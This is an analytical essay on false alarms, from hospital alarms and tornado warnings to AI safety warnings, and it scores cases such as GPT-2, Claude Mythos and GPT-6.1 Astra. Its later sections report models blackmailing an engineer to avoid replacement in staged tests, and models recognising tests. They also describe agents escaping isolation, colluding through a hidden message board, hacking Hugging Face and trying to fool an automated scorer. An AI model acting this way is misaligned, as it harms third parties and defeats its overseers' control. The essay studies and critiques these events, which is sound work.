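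Deciding whether to launch or halt a model is very different from responding to hospital alarms. A developer that tested ten models a year would need almost 19 years to collect as many results as the number of audible alarms one San Francisco hospital bed produced in a day, so sensory overload can hardly explain why it lets a warning pass. The developer also lacks a nurse's best excuse for leaving an alarm, which is that another child may need help at that moment. After a failed test, a developer usually has time to investigate before the launch, even if the delay is expensive.

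Nurses also get feedback that developers lack. A nurse who answers an alarm learns within minutes whether the child was in danger, and soon hears the same type of alarm again. Enough of this practice can produce the skill that the Philadelphia nurses seem to have had. A developer that halts a model may never learn whether the danger was real, and it will be testing a different model by the next warning. Its staff may feel as sure as an experienced nurse about which warnings can wait, but they have had far less chance to learn.

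Nurses and AI developers can doubt a specific source of false alarms without doubting every alarm. A nurse who has found one child's sensor loose three times has reason to doubt that sensor, but no reason to walk more slowly when the alarm sounds for the child in the next room. Similarly, a developer whose deception test keeps mistaking role-play for lying has reason to doubt that test when a model is playing a role, but no reason to doubt a report that a model has broken into another company's computers.

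## The cry-wolf effect in experiments and public warnings

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people become less likely to believe a warning, or to respond to it, because nothing followed earlier warnings. Forecasters worry that it will lead people to ignore tornado warnings in the southeastern United States, where many residents have sat through several without seeing a tornado. A county there gets only two or three tornado warnings a year on average, so the sensory overload that nurses suffer can't explain why a resident ignores one.

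After false alarms, people can trust a warning less but still respond to it, or trust it as much as before but stop responding. A villager who thinks the boy is probably lying may still run up the hill because he doesn't want to risk losing the sheep. His neighbour may think a wolf is as likely as ever but stay in bed because he has already run up the hill three times this week. Researchers call both the cry-wolf effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, define it as distrust of a warning system, while Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, mainly study whether people stop protecting themselves. Some of the disagreement in this field comes from comparing findings about trust with findings about behaviour.

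### Cancelled shocks

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described a series of experiments on the cry-wolf effect. In the basic version, the experimenter told volunteers that they would soon receive an electric shock, then cancelled it. When the experimenter threatened a shock again, the volunteers showed weaker physical signs of fear, such as a smaller rise in heart rate. Other experiments varied the pacing of the warnings, the probability of the threat and the volunteers' opportunity to protect themselves, sometimes under time pressure. Breznitz also tried to restore the warnings' credibility by explaining what had caused the false alarms.

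Weaker fear does not necessarily mean weaker belief, because someone who has already waited for a shock knows what the waiting is like and may be calmer the second time even while fully expecting the shock. Calm people may also protect themselves as well as frightened people do.

The design does resemble one kind of AI warning, the kind that leads a developer to halt a model. A participant can't tell from a cancelled shock whether the threat was real, and the developer can't tell from halting the model whether it would have caused harm.

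### Operators and unreliable alarms

Most laboratory research concerns people who work with automatic alarms. A typical participant plays a pilot or a plant operator and keeps a moving target on course while an alarm monitors for faults. Responding to the alarm takes attention away from steering, so ignoring it helps the participant steer. Researchers control the alarm's predictive value. In 1995, Getty, Swets and colleagues found that people responded more slowly to warnings with a lower predictive value.

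In the same year, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton reported that most people match their response rate to the alarm's reliability. If a quarter of the alarms are true, they answer roughly a quarter of all alarms. Schuler (2024), reviewing this research in the doctoral dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, notes that just under 10 percent of the participants instead ignored the alarm when it was 25 percent reliable and always answered it when it was 75 percent reliable.

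Matching is usually a mistake, though it seems reasonable. If both errors are equally bad and true alarms can't be told apart from false ones, someone who answers the 75 percent alarm every time is right 75 percent of the time, while someone who matches is right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), because the alarms they ignore are as likely to be true as the ones they answer. If missing a danger is a hundred times as bad as responding needlessly, as in Grace's example of the wolf, it is best to answer even the 25 percent alarm every time, but a person who matches would ignore three quarters of the real dangers.

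The cry-wolf effect shrinks when people can check whether an alarm is right. In four experiments from 2014 that Schuler describes, Manzey and colleagues had participants run a simulated chemical plant alongside other work. The alarm's d′ was always 1.09, and at the threshold the team used, it sounded for about 80 percent of faults and about 40 percent of normal cases. The team varied only how common faults were, so the alarm's predictive value ranged from 10 to 90 percent.

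In the first experiment, participants had no way to verify an alarm. Most either followed at least 90 percent of the alarms or ignored at least 90 percent, and they ignored that many only when half or fewer were true. In the second experiment, participants could look up the actual state of the plant, and they ignored far fewer alarms. This improvement persisted when the researchers made checking more laborious, but participants began to ignore alarms again when they were given more of the other work.

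People can also discount invalid warnings too little. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, gave students a visual detection task that resembled controlling a production process, with a warning light to help them. The students partly adjusted to how valid the light was, but those with an invalid light kept responding to it until the end. It was especially hard to ignore when the display combined it with other information they needed.

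People also seem to lose confidence faster than they gain it. In maritime simulations by Hutchinson and colleagues, an automatic aid identified vessels correctly 55 percent of the time in some periods and 95 percent in others. Participants who started with the poor aid were slow to use it more after it improved, while those who started with the good one cut back more sharply after it got worse.

Schuler combined 22 studies in which participants had at least two tasks at once. For every 10 percentage points that the alarms' predictive value fell, the share of alarms people followed without checking fell by about 7 points, and the share they checked rose by about 5. The two figures come from different sets of studies, and the second rests on only three, but they suggest that people checked many of the alarms they no longer followed blindly. By these estimates, people were more likely to check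 an alarm than to follow it blindly when the predictive value was below about 70 percent. A developer that responds to a doubtful test by running a better one is also checking an alarm, and it would be wrong to count this as a cry-wolf effect.

### Compliance and reliance

An alarm also gives information when it is silent. Meyer therefore suggested distinguishing compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is relaxing when it doesn't. False alarms give people a reason to comply less, and misses give them a reason to rely less. For a misalignment test, compliance means halting after a positive result and reliance means deploying after a negative one.

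Dixon and Wickens found in 2006 that false alarms and misses had largely separate effects. Their participants flew ten simulated missions with ten system failures in total, and an imperfect alarm either added five false alarms or missed five of the failures.

A 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared four groups: one with no alarm, one with a perfect alarm, and two with alarms that were 60 percent reliable, one producing only false alarms and the other only misses. As Schuler recounts, the misses reduced only reliance, but the false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. The group with false alarms also did worse at the steering task than both the group with misses and the group with no alarm.

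The alarm in this group never missed a failure, so participants could trust its silence completely. But those who had heard false alarms trusted the silence less too, which was clearly a mistake. A developer could make the same mistake with a deception test that flags many honest models. If the test also flags nearly every deceptive model, a clean result is strong evidence of honesty, despite the many false positives.

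False alarms look less harmful in other experiments. Wickens and Colcombe asked student pilots to watch for conflicts with other aircraft, using alarms that were 75 percent reliable. The pilots did better when the alarm made four false alarms for every miss than when it made equal numbers of each. These results may differ from those of the 2007 experiment because the alarms were more reliable. In an earlier review of 20 studies, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid is worse than none when its reliability is below about 70 percent. The alarms in the 2007 experiment were below that level, while those the student pilots used were above it.

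Gérard and Manzey found people much more sensitive to misses than to false alarms. Participants followed about 25 percent fewer alarms without checking when the share of alarms that were correct fell from 90 to 70 percent. Their unchecked reliance on silence dropped by the same amount when the share of silences that were correct fell only from 98 to 93 percent. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the share of wrong alarms tripled, from 10 to 30 percent, and the share of wrong silences grew three and a half times, from 2 to 7 percent. People may have been reacting to these relative increases in errors. Schuler's combined data show no significant difference between the slopes for false alarms and misses, so neither kind of error is clearly worse for trust in general.

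### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of US National Weather Service tornado warnings are false alarms. Meteorologists call this share the false-alarm ratio. It equals 100 percent minus the predictive value and differs from the false-alarm rate. The ratio varies from place to place, so researchers can study whether people respond less where it is higher.

Simmons and Sutter (2009) analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They estimate that when the local false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12 and 29 percent more people and injured between 14 and 32 percent more. The national ratio fell over the period, which they estimate reduced deaths by 4 to 11 percent.

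The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* explains the result as a cry-wolf effect, in which residents who hear repeated false alarms become less inclined to heed the next one. That is plausible, but the economists counted casualties and did not observe how residents responded to warnings. They controlled for other influences, including the strength and frequency of tornadoes and the length of the warning, though some other difference between regions could still explain part of the pattern.

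Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households within about a month of 17 weather events, most of them tornadoes, and completed 804 interviews. They compared the answers with each county's official false-alarm ratio over about three years.

People had very little idea of the false-alarm ratio in their area. When asked to rate how frequent false alarms were there, from 1 for "never" to 10, 65 percent answered 1 or 2, although the ratio was above 50 percent in most of the counties. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, people in counties with more false alarms did not perceive more of them. Even so, each 10-point increase in the official ratio was associated with about 18 percent lower odds that a household took any protective action, and about 39 percent lower odds that it sheltered rather than did nothing. The number of false alarms people thought there were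 made no detectable difference to their response.

People seem to have become less responsive to warnings without losing belief in them. They may form a habit of staying put without keeping count of false alarms, much as a driver slows less for a railway crossing where no train has ever come. The question about perceptions may also have been a poor measure, since a real tornado had usually just struck nearby and nearly everyone gave a low answer.

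The study's design leaves room for another explanation. Everyone interviewed about an event lived in the same area, so the 804 households supply only about 17 different false-alarm ratios to compare. Two of the events were themselves false alarms, and the ratio included the year of the event. People in those two areas had less reason to shelter because no tornado came, and the same false alarm raised their county's ratio. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution. Their response rate was 11 percent, and their sample over-represented women and people over 65.

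Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio did perceive more false alarms, and that this reduced their trust in the National Weather Service, according to a summary by Demuth, Lazrus and colleagues (2022). Less trust went with a weaker intention to respond to future warnings. Missed tornadoes also reduced trust, so a forecaster who issues fewer warnings to protect trust may lose it by missing more tornadoes. But the responses were hypothetical, and people often act differently from how they say they will.

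Lim and colleagues found almost the reverse when they surveyed more than 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016. On average, participants lived in counties where 87 or 88 percent of the warnings over five years had been false, but they estimated 39 percent. Their estimates did not correlate with the official ratio, which also did not predict whether they had acted on a past warning. People who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to have acted.

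The causation in that last result may be reversed. Someone who took shelter during a false alarm probably remembers it better than someone who slept through it. Acting on warnings would then make people more aware of false alarms, even if that awareness didn't encourage them to act.

| Study | Outcome | Where the official ratio is higher | Where people perceive more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
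| Simmons and Sutter | Deaths and injuries | More casualties | Not measured |
| Trainor and colleagues | Reported action | Less action | No difference |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Trust and intended action | More perceived false alarms | Less trust, weaker intentions |
| Lim and colleagues | Reported action | No difference | Slightly more action |

The two teams' estimates of the official ratio's effect barely overlap, so their disagreement is more than one survey failing to find an effect. Based on the published standard errors, the plausible range for Trainor and colleagues is a fall of 6 to 29 percent in the odds of acting for each 10-point increase in the ratio. The two datasets of Lim and colleagues are compatible with falls of at most about 3 and 6 percent. However, the first range is too narrow because it is based on only 17 events, and the two teams counted different things as action.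 Trainor's team included looking for more information, while Lim's asked about physical steps such as going to a safe place or collecting supplies. Lim's participants were also recalling warnings from an unspecified time, and faulty memories tend to hide a real effect.

Smaller studies are divided in the same way. Lim and colleagues cite a survey of Nebraska students in which those who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter. They also cite a study by Lindell and colleagues that found only a very weak, non-significant link between people's experience of false alarms and their expectations of sheltering.

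LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) ran an experiment, which avoided the problem of comparing counties. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. Salting cost money, and an untreated frost brought a large penalty. The researchers varied the share of false alarms in the advice between groups. Slightly fewer false alarms did not significantly improve compliance, and Lim and colleagues describe the effect of additional false alarms as only moderate. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast helped more. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* similarly reports two experiments in which people trusted tornado warnings more when the warnings included a probability.

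### How large the effect is, and in whom

The estimates are easier to compare if each gives the effect of a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of warnings that are false. For the tornado surveys, suppose half of the households would have acted on a warning before the rise.

| People | Change in response |
|---|---|
| Laboratory operators (Schuler) | Follow about 7 points fewer alarms without checking, and check about 5 points more |
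| Households after 17 weather events (Trainor and colleagues) | Share that acts falls from 50 to about 45 percent |
| Southeastern residents (Lim and colleagues) | No detectable fall; at most from 50 to about 48 percent |

On this evidence, the cry-wolf effect is strong in busy operators who can't check whether an alarm is real, and somewhere between small and absent in the public. Even the larger field estimate is modest compared with other influences. In Trainor and colleagues' results, having no family emergency plan lowered the odds of acting as much as 38 extra points on the false-alarm ratio would, and having no children at home lowered them slightly more. A small average effect can still matter when the danger is deadly, and if Simmons and Sutter are right, it causes deaths every year.

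Lim and colleagues found that residents of mobile homes, which offer little protection from a tornado, perceived fewer false alarms than people in fixed homes and were less inclined to second-guess the next warning. In regressions by Trainor and colleagues, age, sex and race did not predict whether people acted on a warning.

Feedback is one reason for the gap between laboratory and field. In a farm-vehicle simulation that Schuler describes, participants dealt with 240 events in an hour, and in many such experiments they soon learn whether each alarm was right. The average southeastern county had about 13 tornado warnings in five years, and the National Weather Service does not tell the public afterwards which ones were false. Residents have to judge for themselves, and they disagree about what to count. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41 percent described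 a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, while 35 percent described a warning with no good cause. Some of the second group mentioned mistaken spotters or even lies. Residents who think of a false alarm as a lie may not count warnings that were issued in good faith but never verified.

Another reason is that people can check a warning before acting on it. A household can turn on the television or look at the sky, and 55 percent of Lim and colleagues' participants agreed that a false alarm would make them seek more information before acting next time. Manzey's participants did the same when they could look up the state of the plant. Checking is an easy precaution when a fault alarm is doubtful, but a tornado may leave no time for it.

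False alarms also feel different to the public than to operators in an experiment. An operator who answers one loses points on another task and gains nothing, whereas a family that takes shelter and finds the house still standing has had good news. Lim and colleagues' participants reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during the warning, and no more anger. Fifty-eight percent thought they would be more likely to listen and follow directions next time, although 44 percent also expected to be more critical. When asked why they had not acted on a past warning, 1,341 people answered that the storm was no threat to them, and only 459 that they did not believe the alert was accurate.

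AI developers get as few warnings and as little feedback as the public. But like the operators, they lose something when they respond needlessly, and halting a launch brings them little relief. Manzey's experiments suggest that developers will also check warnings less when they have other pressing work.

### Israel in 1973

The best-known case in which professionals, rather than students or householders, may have fallen for the cry-wolf effect comes from Israel. In the spring of 1973, the Israeli government received reports that Egypt was preparing to attack. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war was unlikely. David Elazar, the chief of staff, took the danger more seriously. The army raised its readiness and called up some reserves at considerable expense, but no attack came.

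That autumn Egypt and Syria massed their forces again. Zeira again judged war unlikely, and this time Elazar did not press for a general mobilisation until the morning of October 6, after an overnight warning from a senior Egyptian source. Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon, before most of the reserves could reach the front.

On the cry-wolf reading, the spring alarm raised the threshold for mobilising because it had cost money and had apparently been wrong, so Zeira, who had opposed it, seemed to have been right. Michael Handel, a scholar of military surprise, added that such an alarm may be false only because people heeded it. If Israel's preparations persuaded Egypt to wait, the spring warning was a hit that looked like a false alarm. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt's President Sadat meant to attack in May and postponed, or was never ready to.

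Others think the spring alarm explains little. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, put most of the blame on a theory it called "the conception". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft or missiles to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Intelligence officers who believed this could explain the Egyptian build-up as an exercise and the Syrian one as fear of an Israeli attack. In signal detection terms, they gave the evidence a likelihood ratio near 1, so even a low threshold would not have led them to raise the alarm.

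The historian Uri Bar-Joseph puts more weight on individuals, above all Zeira. By his account, Israel had special listening devices in Egypt that should have given notice of war, and their silence reassured Elazar, who did not know that Zeira had left them switched off. If so, part of the failure came from misplaced reliance on the devices and had nothing to do with earlier false alarms.

Zeira already held his view in the spring, so the false alarm can't have caused it, though it may have made him surer. A cry-wolf effect is more plausible in Elazar and the ministers, who had acted against Zeira's advice once and were slower to do so again. But the spring gave them little reason to trust him more, because anyone who predicted peace every month would also have been right in May.

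A single case can't show which of these explanations is right, since nobody knows what Elazar would have done in October without the false alarm in the spring. An AI company would be in much the same position if its safety team forced a halt, found nothing and later raised a second warning. Its managers would have one apparent false alarm to judge by, and the colleague who had opposed the halt would seem to have been right.

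## Which AI warnings count as false alarms

To measure a cry-wolf effect, researchers need to know which alarms were false. In Philadelphia, physicians checked alarms by reviewing video of the child, and the National Weather Service records whether a tornado followed each tornado warning. Nobody does this for AI warnings, but people already judge their track record. At a conference in December 2024, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem because companies keep releasing systems and the world hasn't ended. But a disaster can fail to follow a warning for several reasons, and only some of them justify discounting the next warning.

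### Six results

| Result | What happened | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The danger was never there, or did not appear by the date given | A false alarm |
| Right but not actionable | The report was accurate, but nobody needed to do anything about it | Not false, though it cost someone the time to check |
| Right but about a weaker system | The system in question could not do the harm, but a later one did it in the way described | A false alarm about that system, and some support for the general claim |
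| Averted by the response | The danger was real, and someone removed it in time | A hit |
| Not yet resolved | The date has not passed, or nobody has evidence either way | Leave it out of the count |
| Borne out | The harm or the behaviour occurred | A correct warning, and a miss for anyone who heard it and did not act |

Hospital researchers distinguish accurate alarms from actionable ones in much the same way. The other distinctions matter more for AI, because AI systems change quickly and halting one destroys the evidence.

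Defenders of a failed warning can nearly always claim that the response averted the danger or that the warning was early, so both claims need evidence. Showing that the response averted the danger requires a comparison with places where nobody responded. Showing that the warning was early requires a later system that caused the predicted harm in the predicted way.

Before looking at the outcome, the scorer also has to specify what the warning claimed would happen, with which system, by when, and how probably. A single warning often contains several claims with different results. Probabilities are even harder to score, because one outcome can hardly refute them. If ten unrelated warnings each correctly gave a 10 percent chance of disaster, there would still be about a 35 percent chance that none of the disasters happened.

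### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which people now attribute to OpenAI. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Critics of misalignment warnings regularly cite this warning, although it was about misuse by people, not misalignment.

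OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that during those nine months staff watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but nobody who seemed to be writing code to do it. They thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. They concluded that the threat from less skilled actors was less immediate than they had thought, though they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had meanwhile shown that they could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extreme ideologies, so misuse was possible even if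 it was rare.

Withholding the full GPT-2 probably prevented little harm. A group of students at Brown University published a similar model, and other organisations released larger ones before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2. Anyone could use the full model after November, but no large wave of misuse is known to have followed. The case is unusually informative because OpenAI eventually released the model and others had released comparable ones in the meantime.

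The alarm was false for GPT-2 itself, at least for the kinds of misuse that outsiders could observe. Some of the harms arrived later, with stronger models. In May 2024 OpenAI disclosed that covert influence operations based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models to write posts and comments. OpenAI had said in 2019 that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent, so it is fair to call the warning premature for GPT-2 but right about stronger models. The 2024 operations are only modest support for it, since OpenAI also found that they had reached few real people.

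The outcome doesn't show whether OpenAI had good grounds for its warning in 2019. The EFF, an American digital rights group, objected at the time that OpenAI was hinting at dangers without backing them up, and that objection would still apply if a wave of fake news had followed.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* describes this as the first such decision by a major developer since GPT-2. As with GPT-2, the warning was mainly about misuse, but Anthropic offered far more evidence than OpenAI had. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports Anthropic's claim that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave eleven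 partners and over 40 other organisations access so they could repair their software first.

Two months later Anthropic began selling a model of this class to the public, with added guardrails. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this a routine of "scare, hype, release" that some of the same people had followed since GPT-2, and pointed out that the world had not ended. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, for example, worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic.

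Neither observation shows that the warning was wrong. Anthropic had not predicted that Mythos would end the world, and it had said in April that it meant to release such models widely once it had suitable safeguards. A fair test would be whether the model could do what Anthropic said it could, and whether an unrestricted release in April would have led to serious attacks.

In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport questions how new the ability was, noting that Anthropic had said much the same about its earlier Opus 4.6, which it said had found over 500 unknown flaws. On a standard cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 percent, which looks like ordinary progress. But finding a flaw is different from writing a program that uses it to break in. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working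 attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. All of these figures come from Anthropic. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, gave some outside support when he said that AI-written security reports had suddenly stopped being rubbish, though he was speaking of AI tools in general.

The claim about ability therefore proved largely correct, but the claim about attacks is unresolved. Attackers had no access for two months while defenders repaired their software, so the outcome would look the same whether the response averted the danger or the danger never existed.

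In July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), one of them was Claude Mythos 5. The disclosure came less than two months after Marcus declared the alarm over, but it does not vindicate the April warning, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview mainly over what human attackers might do with it, whereas in July the models themselves exceeded their instructions.

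### The blackmail tests

Anthropic's best-known warning about misalignment came from a staged test, whose results it published when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model worked as an assistant at a fictional company, where emails showed that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84 percent of runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair, even though the emails said its replacement shared its values.

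A month later Aengus Lynch and colleagues extended the work to 16 models from several developers in *Agentic Misalignment*. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

Anthropic drew modest conclusions. It had built the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and it had seen no such behaviour in real use. It advised companies to be careful about giving models both sensitive information and the power to act without much human oversight, but it did not halt Opus 4. Many headlines left out these qualifications and reported only that AI resorts to blackmail when threatened.

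The narrow claim that these models blackmail people in this set-up was confirmed, and other researchers can check it using the team's published code. The claim that a deployed assistant might do the same is still unresolved. The absence of known cases in 2025 was weak evidence against it, since few companies would have given a model a motive, a secret and an email account at the same time.

Later results are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, hardly ever misbehaved in scenarios of this kind, but often said it suspected a test. Better training might have removed the danger, in which case the response to earlier warnings averted it, or the model might have learned to recognise the tests.

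### The dispute over staged tests

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think that studies of AI scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, have repeated a mistake made by researchers who tried to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s.

Attempts to teach apes language began with striking stories. A chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", and admirers took this as a new compound word. She might equally have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, raised another chimpanzee, Nim, and at first believed that Nim was producing sentences. When Terrace studied the video recordings, he found that Nim was largely copying signs his teachers had just made. Terrace published this in 1979, and most of the funding and interest soon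 disappeared.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in work on scheming. Researchers rely on vivid anecdotes, describe models as if they had human motives and often do not say in advance what result would count against their hypothesis. Many studies lack a control condition, and some come close to instructing the model to misbehave. The team wants experiments that could show when and why scheming occurs, and does not claim that it is impossible or unimportant.

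Several of these criticisms are hard to dispute. The 84 percent blackmail rate comes from one scenario that the designers had refined until it provoked blackmail, so it does not estimate how often the model blackmails people, and multiplying it by a number of users is an error. A model may also be playing a role, as Smith and colleagues showed with Gemini's stage directions.

One reply is that a staged test is meant to show that a failure is possible, which gives the developer a chance to prevent it. An engineer who drives a car into a wall is likewise not estimating how often drivers hit walls. This purpose justifies running the tests but not reporting their results as forecasts.

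Another reply is that some studies do have controls. Lynch and colleagues removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, and harmful behaviour almost disappeared. They also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. If the model had been playing a fictional villain, one would expect the opposite pattern. This is evidence against the role-play explanation but does not refute it, because what a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour.

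In its December 2024 work on scheming, Apollo Research answered the complaint about leading instructions by repeating some tests without the instruction to achieve a goal at all costs. A few models still schemed, though less often.

A model's motive matters to a developer deciding whether to halt, because the developer has to predict what the model will do in other situations. A model that blackmails because it wants to survive is dangerous in different situations from one that is following the plot of a story. Defenders argue that motive matters little, since a blackmail email does its damage whether or not the sender has anything like an intention. That is true of a single email, but it doesn't help the developer predict the model's other behavior.

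### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, agents running on those models got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had scripted this misbehaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that warning signs had been appearing for weeks. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

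| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No halt |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | A shared software store had failed, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the store offline, closed the known holes and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
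| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and began containment the next day |

On June 27 the on-call staff in effect classified the alert as correct but not actionable. The monitor had detected a real scan, and the staff knew its source. A scan may have seemed unremarkable during a hacking test. Two weeks later that classification looked badly wrong, and OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

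Hindsight can also make the alert look better than it was, because investigators who work backwards from a disaster will find the alerts that preceded it but miss identical ones that no disaster followed. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts came to nothing, so nobody outside the company can calculate the alert's predictive value.

It is also uncertain whether stopping the June run would have prevented the attack. The agents in July used a different, previously unknown flaw and built a new message board, and OpenAI's repairs of July 5 and 6 did not stop them. The sign in May may have been more valuable, because the research model behind most of the attack was still in training while the board and the internet access were available. OpenAI found that in one training run agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, and some received rewards after doing so.

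OpenAI invited outside investigators from METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the scorer. They had worked out how to produce the required answers, but believed the scorer would inspect their records and reject an answer obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had apparently never set up that inspection.

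OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could remove non-public information from the published version, though METR states that any removals important to its conclusions are disclosed in the text. METR also delegated much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable".

The Hugging Face incident clearly confirmed the general warning that a model pursuing a goal may use means its developer would reject. OpenAI itself calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some observers have pointed out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test, which helps to explain why the agents succeeded but not why they attempted the attack. METR found that some agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

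The incident also bears on the dispute over staged tests. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and that finding holds however one describes their state of mind. It doesn't depend on the sort of vivid detail that Summerfield and colleagues distrust, such as METR's quotation from an agent that greeted the message board with "OH MY GOD!" However, the agents showed no sign of wanting to avoid replacement, so the attack supports the broad warning behind the blackmail tests but not the specific prediction.

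The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. These incidents are enough to show that the behaviour recurs, but we cannot calculate its rate without knowing how many runs had no such incident.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is the hardest case to score, although it is the closest to a pure deploy-or-halt decision. OpenAI halted the launch because of deception and overreach in its internal tests, but it expressed only moderate confidence. It said that the model had not quite met the bar, which is a much weaker claim than that the model would cause a disaster. In November the company still described the model as shelved.

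The claim about the tests may well be accurate, but no outsider has published a replication. The more important claim, that Astra would have done unacceptable harm in public use, is unresolved and may remain so. Nobody released a copy of Astra, whereas the Brown students released one of GPT-2. OpenAI also did not put Astra on sale two months later, whereas Anthropic did so with a Mythos-class model. If a later model built on the same base behaves well, that could mean the original alarm was false or further training removed a real fault.

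Astra should not be counted as a false alarm or a hit. Someone at OpenAI who opposed the halt can say that nothing was wrong with Astra, and someone who supported it can say that it prevented an incident, but neither has evidence.

### The charge of crying wolf

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Many accusations followed.

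In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign group Pull The Plug, Jones (2026) accuses the industry of "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a product's power. He complains that Coxon and Hubinger offered no evidence, and he lists earlier warnings about mass unemployment, extinction and loss of control, none of which, he claims, has come true. Serazio (2026) also describes such warnings as marketing in his title, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Ingram's earlier *Anthropic’s new Mythos model* adapts the fable of the boy who cried wolf so that the boy is also trying to sell shares in "Wolf Inc." Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues more subtly that the industry has set the terms of the debate, so that both enthusiasts and pessimists end up proclaiming the technology's awesome power.

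Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* argues that people with nothing to sell are just as worried about AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about it, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, has no major AI company behind him. The essay also cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, saying that over half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similar disaster. The survey's summary puts the share at 38 to 51 percent, depending on how the question was worded. The essay adds that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, years before he had a company to promote.

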